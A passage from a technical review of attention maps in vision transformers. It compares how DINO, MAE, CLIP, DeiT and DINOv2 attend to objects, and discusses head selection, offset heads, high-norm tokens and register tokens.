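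The map may barely change after randomization for either of two reasons. The method may be insensitive to the network, as guided backpropagation is, in which case its maps can't be used to compare objectives. Or the untrained network may respond more to the object, as Cao and Wu propose, in which case the map is accurate for both networks. A deletion test on each network can help distinguish these cases. If covering the marked region changes the untrained network's representation more than covering a region of the same size elsewhere, the network depends on that region, and the architecture accounts for at least part of what the trained network's map shows.

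## Attention maps of published vision transformers

A vision transformer computes attention weights whenever it processes an image, so researchers can read a map from a published network without using a probe or repeatedly masking the image. The claim that networks trained without labels attend to objects rests largely on these maps.

### The object masks of DINO

Caron and colleagues made masks from the patches that the CLS token attended to most in the last layer, and compared them with the annotated objects in the PASCAL VOC 2012 validation images. They did this for small transformers that were trained with DINO, trained with labels, or left with random weights. The table gives the Jaccard scores in percent.

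| Training | ViT-S/16 | ViT-S/8 |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 22.0 | 21.8 |
| With labels | 27.3 | 23.7 |
| DINO | 45.9 | 44.7 |

A map can score 22 without any sensitivity to objects. If an object fills a quarter of the picture and the mask is a random 60% of the patches, the two would share 15% of the picture and together cover 70%, for a score of about 21. Marking the whole picture would score 25. The label-trained networks therefore score close to what a map with no information could. Compared with random weights, training with labels added 5.3 points with 16-pixel patches and 1.9 with 8-pixel patches, while DINO added 23.9 and 22.9.

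These networks have six heads per layer, and the scores depend on which one supplies the mask. According to the caption, the displayed masks come from the best head of each model, but it is unclear whether the scores use one head for all pictures or the best head for each picture. The choice can change the scores a lot. If one head scores 60 and 20 on two pictures and another scores 20 and 60, either head alone averages 40, but using the best head for each picture gives 60. Choosing a head for each picture also favors networks whose heads specialize, and Caron and colleagues show DINO heads that mark different objects or parts in the same picture, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes. This could account for some of the 18.6-point gap between DINO and the supervised ViT-S/16. The threshold is also uncertain, since the main text gives 60% of the attention and the appendix gives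 80% for the same three ViT-S/16 scores.

The appendix also gives ViT-S/16 scores of 47.8 for BYOL, 46.8 for SwAV and 46.3 for MoCo-v2, which also train without labels. DINO scores lowest of the four but recognizes ImageNet classes best, with 74.5% accuracy in a nearest-neighbor vote against 64.4% to 66.6% for the others. So object-shaped attention is not specific to self-distillation, and a network with slightly better masks can be clearly worse at recognition.

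DINO's small local crops are not the main cause of its object masks either. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025), a survey of DINO and its successors, argues that such crops encourage a network to learn meaningful correspondences between parts and wholes. But DINO trained without them still scored 45.1 for overlap with objects. Removing them lowered that score by less than one point, and nearest-neighbor accuracy by about five.

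All of these label-free methods use joint-embedding objectives, so the scores don't cover masked reconstruction. They also exclude convolutional networks, so they aren't evidence for or against Caron and colleagues' claim that object outlines emerge less clearly in those networks. The well-known pictures of DINO's attention also benefit from higher resolution. They come from images scaled to 480 pixels, which gives a ViT-S/8 3,600 patches, compared with 784 at the usual size.

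### Six training methods on one architecture

Walmer and colleagues extended the comparison to masked reconstruction and image-text training. They compared six published ViT-B/16 networks: a supervised one, CLIP, DINO, MoCo-v3 (the version of MoCo adapted to transformers), MAE and BEiT. For every head in every layer, they averaged the CLS attention map over 5,000 ImageNet images, 100 from each of 50 classes. The average maps differ most between networks from the middle layers onward.

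The average attention maps of DINO and MoCo-v3 are mostly blobs in the center. Walmer and colleagues explain that these heads follow the main object, which photographers tend to put in the middle. A head that attended to the center of every picture would produce the same blob, but their maps of single pictures support the explanation because the attention there tends to follow the object.

The average attention maps of MAE and BEiT vary more across heads. Walmer and colleagues think this is because both methods have to reconstruct every region, so attention in the late layers must cover more of the image. A single head can still mark the object, however. MAE's last-layer maps often align well with objects, and the best heads of MAE and BEiT overlap with objects about as much as DINO's do. The MAE result fits the high hit rate that Rammohan and colleagues measured for MAE on Waterbirds. BEiT's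 last-layer maps correspond poorly to objects, possibly because that layer is used for decoding.

The supervised network and CLIP show what Walmer and colleagues call sparse repeating patterns. A few patches at seemingly arbitrary positions receive strong attention, and the same positions recur across heads and layers. This happens whether the query is the CLS token or a patch. The positions change from image to image, so a fixed preference for certain grid positions can't explain them.

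Walmer and colleagues hypothesize that these layers have finished analyzing the layout of the scene and are computing the final decision. Two observations are consistent with this. First, the CLS representations keep getting better at separating the classes in these layers, even as the maps lose their spatial meaning. Second, the attention layers' output changes relative to the residual connections, which carry each token's previous state past a layer and add it to that layer's output. In the supervised network and CLIP, the previous state and the output are similar at first but become very different at about the depth where the sparse patterns appear, while in DINO and MoCo-v3 they stay similar. So the processing changes at that point, but neither observation shows what information the few strongly attended patches hold.

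The six networks fall into different groups when one measures how far attention reaches. If $a_{ij}$ is the weight with which patch $i$ draws on patch $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them, the attention distance of patch $i$ is

$$D_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, d_{ij}.$$

Walmer and colleagues calculated the average attention distance for every head, after scaling the patch grid to a square with sides of length one. All six networks have many long-range heads in the first layers and shorter distances around layers 3 to 6. Distances then rise again in the supervised network, CLIP, DINO and MoCo-v3, whose last layers contain only long-range heads. In MAE and BEiT, the average distance stays lower, and the late layers mix short-range and long-range heads.

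In attention range, DINO is closer to a supervised transformer than to MAE. The range differs between models whose objective is computed on one representation of the whole image and models whose objective is computed on predictions for individual patches. Using human labels makes little difference to the range, although it may affect where the long-range attention falls.

### What all six networks have in common

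Walmer and colleagues examined the depth at which attention begins to follow objects by thresholding the CLS maps of every layer and comparing them with object outlines in 5,294 pictures from PartImageNet, a dataset with annotated object parts. For the best head in each layer, the overlap levels off around layers 3 to 6 in all six networks. In the supervised network and CLIP, it then falls around the middle layers, as the sparse patterns emerge. Results on 5,000 COCO pictures were very similar.

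The DINO result covers only the last layer, where the supervised network appears not to have learned to separate objects from backgrounds. Measurements at every layer show that some heads in its earlier layers do so fairly well, but that later layers lose this alignment. The training objective may therefore matter less for whether a transformer finds the object than for whether its attention stays on it in late layers.

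The finding has two weaknesses. Picking the best of 12 heads raises the score of any layer, and Walmer and colleagues describe chance scores only for their tests of features and downstream tasks. Testing a network with random weights would show how much of the plateau comes from the selection. The finding also depends on the choice of query. When they averaged the attention of all patch tokens instead of using the CLS token, CLIP's overlap with objects rose sharply in the last layer, where its CLS maps are poor.

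The second shared property is that some heads attend to patches at a fixed offset, such as immediately to the left of the current patch. Walmer and colleagues call these offset local attention heads and found them in all 20 transformers they examined, including the six main ones. They centered each patch's attention map on that patch, then averaged the maps over patches and pictures, so a head that attends to the left shows up as a bright spot left of center. Other heads attend almost entirely to the patch itself, to a soft neighborhood around it, or along a row or column.

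Offset heads let a transformer treat neighboring patches differently depending on their direction, an ability built into convolution. A convolutional filter has separate weights for the left and right neighbors, so it can detect an eye to the left of a beak. Attention has no built-in weights for each direction, and a head that treats all nearby patches alike can register that both features are close but not which side each is on. Position codes let a transformer learn to attend in a particular direction, because a query can match the key of the next position regardless of what the two patches show.

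These heads appear under every objective tested, so their most likely cause is the architecture together with the structure of photographs. Walmer and colleagues suggest that such heads are necessary in vision transformers, but finding them in every network doesn't establish that. Testing it would require preventing a transformer from forming them and seeing whether it still learned. The objective does affect where they occur. They are typically confined to the first three to six layers in the supervised, CLIP, DINO and MoCo-v3 networks, but also occur deeper in MAE and BEiT.

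### Model size and patch size

The supplement to the study covers 20 published transformers trained with the same six methods, ranging from ViT-Small to ViT-Huge, with patches of 8 to 32 pixels. Within each method, attention distance changes with relative depth in much the same way regardless of model or patch size. For the self-supervised methods, attention usually overlaps slightly better with objects when models are larger or patches are smaller. But in Caron and colleagues' test, DINO scored slightly lower with 8-pixel patches than with 16-pixel ones, so any benefit of smaller patches seems small and depends on the test.

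Patch size has a much larger effect on the sparse patterns. With 32-pixel patches, an image has 49 patches instead of 196. Supervised networks with 32-pixel patches still show sparse patterns, but they also attend somewhat to objects. The change is larger in CLIP. CLIP ViT-B/16 has sparse patterns throughout its later layers, whereas CLIP ViT-B/32 has mostly round, central blobs like those of DINO and MoCo-v3, and its late CLS maps overlap much better with objects. Both were trained to match images with captions, so image-text training does not by itself produce the sparse patterns.

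Walmer and colleagues suggest that the patterns may be a sign of overfitting, since they are weaker in networks that process fewer tokens. That would be somewhat surprising for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. The patterns could possibly depend on how many redundant patches an image contains. A plain sky fills more patches when the patches are small, and a network could use some of them for purposes unrelated to the sky. The comparison can't distinguish these explanations.

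### Contrastive learning against masked reconstruction

The maps so far mostly show what the CLS token attends to. *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) instead examined what the patch tokens attend to, and compared two ways of training without labels. Its main networks were ViT-B/16 models trained on ImageNet with MoCo-v3 and with SimMIM, a masked reconstruction method that, unlike MAE, makes its predictions with only a shallow output network. Attention reached much farther across the image in MoCo-v3 than in SimMIM, especially in the later layers.

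They also found that, in the later layers of MoCo-v3, patches in different places have almost the same attention map. A patch on the object and a patch in the background both attend to the object's outline. In SimMIM, each patch attends mainly to its surroundings and to patches that resemble it.

Park and colleagues measure this with normalized mutual information, which is low when the map hardly depends on the query. They treat the query position $q$ as uniformly random over the $N$ patches and let the attention weights give the probability of each key position $k$:

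$$p(q,k) = \frac{1}{N}\, a_{qk}, \qquad \mathrm{NMI} = \frac{I(q,k)}{\sqrt{H(q)\,H(k)}},$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the two positions and $H$ is entropy. Take a picture with two patches. If both have the weights (0.8, 0.2), knowing the query reveals nothing about the key, and the measure is 0. If the first has (0.8, 0.2) and the second has (0.2, 0.8), the maps are just as concentrated, but the measure is 0.28. If each patch attends only to itself, it is 1.

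An offset head also scores close to 1, because each query attends to its own neighbor. This may explain an exception that Park and colleagues found in the third layer of MoCo-v3, where some heads have values near 1, far above the others in that layer. Walmer and colleagues give a third-layer head from the same kind of network as an example of an offset head.

The same contrast between the two types of objective appeared when comparing DINO with MAE and BEiT, and when comparing smaller MoCo-v3 and SimMIM models. MAE was less extreme than SimMIM. Its maps depended less on the query in the encoder's late layers and more in the separate decoder, so some of the pattern in SimMIM's last layers may come from decoding.

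Park and colleagues conclude that masked reconstruction captures mainly local patterns and may make whole objects harder to recognize. This conclusion and the object-shaped maps that Walmer and colleagues found for MAE can both hold, because local attention between patches does not prevent the CLS token from gathering information from the whole object.

Whole-image objectives appear to push late attention toward a map shared across queries, whether or not they use labels. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned SimMIM with labels, its late attention maps became much less dependent on the query, and so closer to those of MoCo-v3, which is trained without labels. In Walmer and colleagues' supervised network, the same sparse patterns appear for both the CLS token and the patches. Whole-image objectives may differ in whether the shared map follows the object.

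The strongest evidence that the objective causes this comes from a network that Park and colleagues trained with both losses at once,

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$, the maps in the early layers depended on the query, as in SimMIM, and those in the last layers converged on one shape, as in MoCo-v3. A moderately weighted contrastive term was therefore enough to change late attention without a change in architecture. In another experiment, MoCo-v3's attention was confined to a neighborhood around each patch. As the neighborhood shrank, accuracy with a linear probe fell and accuracy after fine-tuning rose, which suggests that the shared long-range maps help to separate images but waste some of the network's capacity.

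The formula for attention shows what a shared map does to the tokens. If every patch uses the same weights $a_j$, the layer adds the same vector $c = \sum_j a_j v_j$ to all of them. For any two patches $i$ and $k$,

$$(x_i + c) - (x_k + c) = x_i - x_k,$$

so the layer leaves the differences within the picture as they were. Another picture has a different $c$, so the layer can move the two pictures apart. Park and colleagues observed nearly this behavior in MoCo-v3, where attention shifted all the tokens of a picture together. In SimMIM it moved them in different directions and increased the distances between them.

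### Why an attention weight is not a measure of influence

The vector $c$ depends on the values as well as the weights, and a map shows only the weights. For the CLS token, the full update in an attention layer is

$$x'_{\text{CLS}} = x_{\text{CLS}} + \sum_h W_h \sum_j a_j^h v_j^h,$$

where $h$ runs over the heads and $W_h$ is the learned matrix that converts a head's output back to the format of the tokens. A patch with a large weight contributes little if its value vector is short or if $W_h$ maps it to almost nothing. Contributions from two patches or two heads can also cancel.

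Consider one head, with single numbers in place of vectors and $W_h = 1$. The CLS token starts at 5. A bird patch has weight 0.7 and value 1, and a water patch has weight 0.3 and value 5. The new state is

$$5 + 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 5 = 7.2.$$

The map highlights the bird, but the bird patch contributes only 0.7 to the new state, less than the water patch's 1.5. The residual connection carried over most of the result, 5 out of 7.2, from the previous state, and no map of this layer can show where it originally came from.

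By the last layers, a patch token also contains information from other patches, which earlier layers have mixed in, beginning with the neighbors that offset heads draw on. If four fifths of the water token's value came from the bird in this way, 1.2 of its contribution of 1.5 would come from the bird.

| Measure | Bird | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Weight times value | 0.7 | 1.5 |
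| Traced back to the image | 1.9 | 0.3 |

Correcting for the value vectors reverses the ranking of the regions, and also correcting for the mixing between tokens in earlier layers reverses it again. The original map happened to highlight the right region, but the attention weights did not guarantee that it would.

A token's effect on the output also depends on later layers, which can amplify, overwrite or leave unused what one layer added to the CLS token. DINO applies its loss only to the final CLS token, and in the last layer a patch query's attention changes only the final state of that patch, so those attention weights cannot affect the output that DINO trains. Maps of them may be useful for segmentation, but they do not show what the CLS output depends on. The convergence that Park and colleagues found extends over several layers, so this exception does not apply to most of it.

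Walmer and colleagues' results show that an attention map can be a poor guide to the information a network's CLS token holds. In a nearest-neighbor test on ImageNet with the final CLS token, their supervised network reached 83.8%, DINO 76.1% and MAE 45.2%. The supervised network had trained on the labels used in this test, so the scores aren't a fair comparison of the objectives. But they show that its CLS token holds ample information about the object, even though its late attention falls on a few scattered patches. The token could have gathered that information in earlier layers, or those patches could carry information collected from the object. MAE's attention often follows the object, but the class is hard to read from its CLS token.

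An occlusion test could show whether a supervised transformer depends on the object even when its attention map highlights scattered patches. If hiding the object changed the final CLS representation more than hiding those patches did, the network would depend on the object. Attention maps are still good evidence of how information moves within a layer, which is the subject of the findings on distance, offset heads and shared maps.

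### What the published networks leave open

Walmer and colleagues studied six main networks with the same architecture and input size. They did not train the networks themselves, so the training data and recipes differ. The table follows their account.

| Network | Training images | Main augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | random image alterations, blending of pairs of pictures |
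| CLIP | 400 million captioned images | square crops |
| DINO | ImageNet | global and local crops, color changes, blur |
| MoCo-v3 | ImageNet | two crops, flips, color changes, blur |
| MAE | ImageNet | crops |
| BEiT | ImageNet | crops, flips, color changes |

The two networks with sparse patterns are also the only two trained on more than the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, so we can't tell from these six networks whether the patterns come from labels and captions or from larger and more varied data. The supervised network was also trained in two stages, and any of its late-layer attention patterns could come from either stage.

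Caron and colleagues trained DINO on ImageNet and compared it with transformers trained on ImageNet labels. The supervised networks' last-layer maps also matched objects poorly, so poor alignment does not require a larger data set. However, a Jaccard score can't show whether those maps contained the same sparse patterns, because many different maps can have the same low overlap with the objects.

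Augmentation is also confounded with the objective. DINO and MoCo-v3 use strong color changes and blur, which make color and fine texture less reliable for matching two views and may favor shape. MAE uses neither. A difference between MAE's attention maps and those of the other two could come from the loss, the augmentation or both. Comparing model sizes within one method doesn't separate these effects, since the sizes mostly share a training recipe.

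Each method also usually has only one published network per size, so the variation between training runs is unknown. This matters little for a pattern that appears in 20 networks, such as offset heads, but more for a small difference in score, such as the 1.9 points between DINO and BYOL.

MAE's object-shaped maps show that a transformer can attend to objects without a joint-embedding objective, and CLIP ViT-B/32 shows that it can do so when trained with captions. Some supervised transformers also segment objects after changes to their design or training, so training with labels doesn't prevent it either. These examples can refute general claims more easily than they can identify a cause. The comparison of DINO with DeiT, a supervised transformer trained on ImageNet alone, comes closer to isolating the effect of the objective.

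## Matched comparisons of objective, size, patch size and data

Rammohan and colleagues compared DeiT and DINO, both ViT-S/16 models trained on ImageNet-1K. DeiT was trained with the labels and DINO without them. The table gives the attention mass and hit rate of their last-layer CLS maps on 5,794 Waterbirds pictures and 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures.

| Network | Waterbirds mass | Waterbirds hit rate | ImageNet mass | ImageNet hit rate |
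|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S/16, with labels | 0.394 | 0.157 | 0.442 | 0.301 |
| DINO ViT-S/16, without labels | 0.689 | 0.939 | 0.681 | 0.849 |

DINO places 30 percentage points more of its attention on the bird than DeiT does, and 24 points more on the ImageNet object. The gap in hit rate, which measures how often the most-attended patch lies in the object's box, is much larger. On average, 39% of DeiT's attention is inside the bird's box, but its most-attended patch lies there only 16% of the time, so its strongest peaks fall on the background more often than the rest of its attention does. A few strongly attended background patches would produce this pattern, and Walmer and colleagues saw such patches in another supervised transformer.

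### How closely the two recipes match

The two models share an architecture, patch size and training images. Their training recipes differ, though Rammohan and colleagues describe the models as identical except for the objective. Giakoumoglou, Floros and colleagues (2026), in *ViTAMINS Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers with Synthetic Hard Negatives*, list 300 epochs for the supervised ViT-S and mark the published DINO as trained for more epochs and with multi-crop augmentation, which combines global and local crops.

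DINO and DeiT-S probably also differ in how their training images were altered. DINO changes colors and blurs its crops. DeiT III, a later version of the DeiT recipe, uses RandAugment, which applies random alterations; Mixup, which blends two pictures; and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one picture into another (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*). If DeiT-S was trained on similar mixtures, many of its training pictures contained parts of two objects, which could itself discourage attention from settling on one.

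Multi-crop training is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because DINO's object masks were almost as good without local crops in Caron and colleagues' test. Longer training does not seem necessary either. Giakoumoglou and colleagues trained several label-free ViT-S/16 networks for 300 epochs without multi-crop, and the networks' CLS attention separates the object from the background in their example pictures. This evidence is weaker because they give no localization scores for these maps.

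Augmentation is harder to rule out, because these label-free networks were all trained with strong color changes and blur. Comparing DeiT with DINO therefore shows a large combined effect of the objective and its usual augmentation. Separating the two would require training a supervised ViT-S with DINO's augmentation, or DINO with DeiT's.

### Contrastive learning and self-distillation under one recipe

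Giakoumoglou and colleagues also compared label-free objectives with one another. Their method, ViTAMINS, is contrastive. It compares the representation $q$ of one view with the representation $k$ of another view of the same picture and with 4,096 stored representations $n$ of other pictures, called negatives. It then adds 768 synthetic negatives $s$, made for example by blending $q$ with the stored negatives most similar to it. The loss is

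$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{q\cdot k/\tau}}{e^{q\cdot k/\tau} + \sum_{n} e^{q\cdot n/\tau} + \sum_{s} e^{q\cdot s/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = 0.2.$$

Without the last sum, this is the loss of MoBY, an earlier contrastive method. Replacing the whole expression with the squared distance $\tfrac12\lVert q-k\rVert^2$ gives BYOL, which uses no negatives. The three methods therefore differ mainly in their loss. Giakoumoglou and colleagues trained all three, and their reproduction of DINO, for 300 epochs without multi-crop.

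The comparison uses DAVIS 2017, a video segmentation benchmark. The test provides an object's outline in one frame and carries it forward by matching patch features between frames, with no further training. It therefore measures the patch features rather than the attention map. The score averages region overlap and contour accuracy. All figures in the table are percentages for ViT-S/16.

| Network | Linear probe | Nearest-neighbor vote | Video segmentation |
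|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL, reproduced | 70.3 | 62.5 | 41.3 |
| DINO, reproduced | 72.3 | 66.5 | 39.1 |
| MoBY, reproduced | 72.3 | 64.3 | 42.2 |
| ViTAMINS | 73.1 | 71.0 | 44.3 |
| DINO, published | 77.0 | 74.5 | 61.8 |

Among the four networks with the shared recipe, contrastive learning does slightly better at video segmentation than self-distillation. Giakoumoglou and colleagues conclude that segmentation ability is not exclusive to methods like DINO. Earlier scores from Caron and colleagues support this, since MoCo-v2 produced object masks as good as DINO's. The reproduced DINO score is reported as 39.1, but its two components, 40.3 and 39.2, average 39.75. DINO would come last with either figure.

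The published DINO scores 22.7 points higher than the reproduction. The stated differences are that the published network trained for longer and used multi-crop, but no experiment tests these separately, and there are reasons to doubt that they explain the whole gap. The reproduction's linear-probe accuracy is 72.3%, close to the 72.5% of an original DINO trained for 300 epochs without multi-crop. The reproduction and the published network also differ much less on image retrieval. On a test using Oxford landmarks, the reproduction scored 39.0 to the published network's 37.2 at medium difficulty, and 11.5 to its 13.7 on the hard version.

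Differences in evaluation could also explain the gap. All four networks that Giakoumoglou and colleagues trained score between 39 and 44 with ViT-S, whatever their objective, while the three published networks in their comparison score about 62. The rows for the published networks lack two of the detailed scores that the others have, which suggests that those results came from the original papers and possibly from different evaluation code. Running the published DINO through the new evaluation would show whether this is the cause. Until then, the 22.7-point gap can't be attributed to training length and cropping.

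The same experiment compares two objectives across two architectures, because Giakoumoglou and colleagues also trained Swin-T, a transformer that computes attention within shifting windows. Moving from BYOL to ViTAMINS raised the segmentation score by 3.0 points in ViT-S and by 3.2 in Swin-T (34.4 to 37.6), so the effect of the objective differed by only 0.2 points between architectures. Swin-T scored nearly 7 points lower than ViT-S with either objective. Swin-T merges patches as depth increases, and the coarser grid may explain part of that gap.

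### Size, patch size and training data beside the objective

The table compares the difference between DeiT and DINO with other differences that Rammohan and colleagues measured.

| Factor | Networks compared | Waterbirds mass | Waterbirds hit rate | ImageNet mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels or none | DeiT-S/16 → DINO ViT-S/16 | 0.394 → 0.689 | 0.157 → 0.939 | 0.442 → 0.681 |
| Label-free objective | MAE ViT-B/16 → DINO ViT-B/16 | 0.474 → 0.649 | 0.879 → 0.934 | 0.551 → 0.659 |
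| Size | DINOv3 ViT-S/16 → ViT-7B/16 | 0.767 → 0.577 | 0.913 → 0.798 | 0.723 → 0.649 |
| Patch size | DINO ViT-S/16 → ViT-S/8 | 0.689 → 0.757 | 0.939 → 0.978 | 0.681 → 0.720 |
| Image-text corpus | OpenAI CLIP → OpenCLIP, ViT-L/14 | – | 0.172 → 0.815 | – |

Switching from DeiT to DINO has the largest effect on attention mass in the table. DINOv3 loses 19 points on Waterbirds, but only with a 320-fold increase in parameters. The loss between neighboring sizes is often small, such as the 4 points from ViT-S/16 to ViT-B/16 in the original DINO.

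In all five self-supervised families that Rammohan and colleagues tested, the smallest network put more attention on the object than the largest did, on both data sets. The decline is not always steady. On ImageNet, DINOv3's attention mass on the object rises from 0.723 in ViT-S to 0.740 in ViT-B before it falls. In DINOv2 and DINOv3, the training method also changes with size, because Meta trained the smaller networks to imitate the largest. The iBOT networks were not trained this way, and their mass still falls from 0.696 in ViT-S/16 to 0.557 in ViT-L/16.

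The effect of patch size depends on model size. With finer patches, DINO's mass on Waterbirds rose by 6.8 points in ViT-S but by only 2.2 in ViT-B (0.649 to 0.671), an interaction of −4.6 points. Caron and colleagues' masks showed a slight effect in the opposite direction.

The two CLIP networks have the same architecture and objective, but OpenCLIP trained on LAION-2B, about two billion captioned images, and OpenAI's CLIP on 400 million. Their hit rates differ by 64 points, but hit rate depends on a single patch in each picture. Across OpenCLIP model sizes, hit rate ranges from 0.166 to 0.815, while mass stays between 0.480 and 0.561. Different organizations trained the two networks, so they may differ in more than their training data.

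Training without labels does not by itself produce object-centered attention. MAE ViT-L/16, which is trained without labels, puts 0.376 of its attention on the bird, slightly less than the 0.394 for the much smaller, supervised DeiT-S. However, the two models differ in size as well as objective, and MAE scores higher on ImageNet mass (0.507 against 0.442) and Waterbirds hit rate (0.370 against 0.157).

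The ViT-B/16 versions of MAE, iBOT and DINO are more closely matched, since all three were trained on ImageNet-1K without labels. On Waterbirds, MAE's mass is 0.474, iBOT's 0.639 and DINO's 0.649. iBOT also uses masking, so masking alone can't explain MAE's lower mass. MAE lacks the self-distillation that iBOT and DINO use, but it also lacks DINO's color changes and blur, and either difference could lower its mass.

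### Background tokens that hold global information

Larger networks usually have more attention heads, and averaging over heads flattens a map. For $H$ heads with maps $a^h$, the entropy $S$, which is high for an even map, satisfies

$$S\Big(\frac1H\sum_h a^h\Big) \ge \frac1H\sum_h S(a^h).$$

Rammohan and colleagues tested whether averaging over more heads explains the effect of size. DINOv2's ViT-G has 24 heads and ViT-S has 6, so they averaged only the 6 most concentrated heads of ViT-G. On Spawrious, a set of dog pictures with misleading backgrounds, this raised the share of attention on the most-attended tenth of the patches from 50% to 72%. But when they classified crops taken around the peaks of the attention map, accuracy fell slightly, from 86.3% to 85.7%, so the heads' attention was concentrated on things other than the dog.

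*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) offers a better-supported explanation, based on the norms (vector lengths) of patch tokens at the output of DINOv2. In the largest network, most norms were below 100, but 2.37% of tokens had norms above 150. These high-norm tokens became distinct at about layer 15 of 40 and appeared only after a third of training. Of six model sizes, only the three largest had them. They typically lay on patches that closely resembled their neighbors, such as those in a uniform background.

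Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes to find out what high-norm tokens contain. The probes identified a patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from a high-norm token. For recognizing aircraft models, a single ordinary token gave 17.1% accuracy, a high-norm token 79.1% and the CLS token 87.3%. High-norm tokens thus hold less information about their own patch and more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues propose that the network reuses redundant patches to store and process global information. A bright background spot in an attention map may therefore mark where the network has stored information about the object.

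They tested the proposal by adding register tokens, which start from learned values, take part in attention like any other token and are discarded at the end. After retraining with registers, DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT III no longer had high-norm patch tokens. In DINOv2, the registers now had the high norms and held the global information. ImageNet accuracy barely changed. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how to remove high-norm tokens without retraining by editing the activations of the neurons that create them.

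High-norm tokens might also explain part of DeiT's low score. Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in the small version of DeiT III but not in DINO, so the tokens do not require a large network. However, Darcet and colleagues' object discovery results suggest that these tokens are not the main reason supervised networks localize poorly. Their study used LOST, which finds objects from the similarity of patch features, and measured the percentage of PASCAL VOC 2007 pictures in which LOST located an object correctly.

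| Network | Without registers | With registers |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT III, with labels | 11.7 | 27.1 |
| DINOv2, without labels | 35.3 | 55.4 |
| Difference | 23.6 | 28.3 |

Registers helped both networks but did not shrink the difference between them, which stayed almost the same on VOC 2012 and COCO. The comparison is imperfect because DeiT III was a ViT-B and DINOv2 a ViT-L, and because LOST used different internal features for each. It still suggests that supervised training affects how patches represent objects in ways not explained by these background tokens.

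High norm and high attention are also separate properties. Baxevanakis and colleagues found patches in DINOv2's ViT-L that received very strong attention but had ordinary norms. Neither they nor Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens in DINOv2's ViT-B, yet when Rammohan and colleagues used the version without registers, the hit rate fell sharply at layer 9. Strong attention to the background can therefore appear in a network whose token norms look normal.

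In OpenCLIP, Darcet and colleagues found the artifacts in the keys and queries but not in the values, so a large attention weight on an artifact patch may have little effect. Registers did not improve OpenCLIP's object discovery (38.8 without them, 37.1 with them).

### The late shift of attention to registers

Registers reduce the effect of model size but don't remove it. From ViT-S to ViT-G, DINOv2's attention mass on Waterbirds falls by 37 points without registers and by 21 with them. On ImageNet, registers shrink the drop from 25 points to 7. Attention to background tokens thus accounts for a large part of the size effect, especially on ImageNet.

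Much of the remaining difference arises in the last layers. Rammohan and colleagues measured attention mass in every layer of DINOv2 with registers. It is highest in the last layer of ViT-S and ViT-B, but peaks at layer 21 of 24 in ViT-L and layer 32 of 40 in ViT-G. In both larger models, it then falls by 12 to 13 points on Waterbirds and 4 to 6 on ImageNet. This earlier peak resembles Walmer and colleagues' finding that supervised transformers align better with objects in their middle layers.

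In ViT-G, the decline coincides with a shift of attention from patches to registers. On Waterbirds, the registers' share of CLS attention rises from 41% at layer 32 to 55% in the last layer, while the patches' share falls from 57% to 40%. This shift does not by itself lower the localization score, which counts only the attention on patches. But the share of patch attention inside the box around the bird also falls, from about 74% to 61%. Multiplying this share by the patches' share of CLS attention gives a rough estimate of how much of the total attention goes to the bird, about 42% at layer 32 and 24% in the last layer.

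By these figures, about 13 points of the 21-point gap between ViT-S and ViT-G on Waterbirds come from ViT-G's decline after layer 32. The other 8 remain when comparing ViT-G's best layer with ViT-S's last. On ImageNet, choosing ViT-G's best layer closes most of the gap.

The choice of layer matters for MAE too. Rammohan and colleagues used ImageNet boxes to pick the layer in each network that localized objects best, then classified Waterbirds from crops around that layer's attention peaks. For MAE ViT-L, this raised accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background by 15 points compared with using the last layer. The mass of 0.376 is for that network's last layer, and an earlier layer locates the bird better.

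Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, tested what the shift to registers means for the output. They let the CLS token in the last attention layer of DINOv2 draw only on patches or only on registers, then compared the result with the layer's normal output. Let the rows of $X$ be the normal outputs for a set of pictures and those of $Y$ the restricted ones, both centered on zero. Their measure of similarity was

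$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^\top XX^\top)\,\mathrm{tr}(YY^\top YY^\top)}},$$

which equals 1 when both sets of outputs have the same pattern of similarities between pictures.

In the small and base networks, patches alone reproduced this pattern almost perfectly. In the larger networks the match was poor, and in the giant network the registers alone came closer to the normal output than the patches did. For one picture with a clean-looking attention map, the patches' contribution was unrelated in direction to the attention layer's full output (cosine similarity −0.009). So in a large network, a tidy map over the patches can leave out most of the information the CLS token receives in that layer. The registers must have collected their information about the picture in earlier layers, and a last-layer map can't show which patches it came from.

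A large network can have lower attention mass on the object without relying more on the background. On Waterbirds, a linear classifier on DINOv2's ViT-G features classified 92.8% of images correctly for the hardest combination of bird and background, compared with 72.7% for ViT-S. But ViT-S's attention map located the bird better. When Rammohan and colleagues gave ViT-G a single crop chosen from ViT-S's attention, this accuracy rose to 94.4%. With a crop chosen from ViT-G's own last-layer map, it fell to 89.9%.

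## Experiments that change the architecture or the optimizer

DeiT and DINO share an architecture, so comparing them can't show whether a different network would learn object-shaped attention from labels. Testing that requires keeping the labels and changing the network or its optimizer. Other experiments train different networks with the same label-free objective.

### A transformer derived from a compression goal

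Yu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers*, trained CRATE, a transformer whose designers derived each layer as a step toward an explicit goal. *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) had introduced the architecture. CRATE treats the tokens of a picture, which form the columns of a matrix $Z$, as lying near several low-dimensional subspaces, one for each attention head. Its layers are meant to increase

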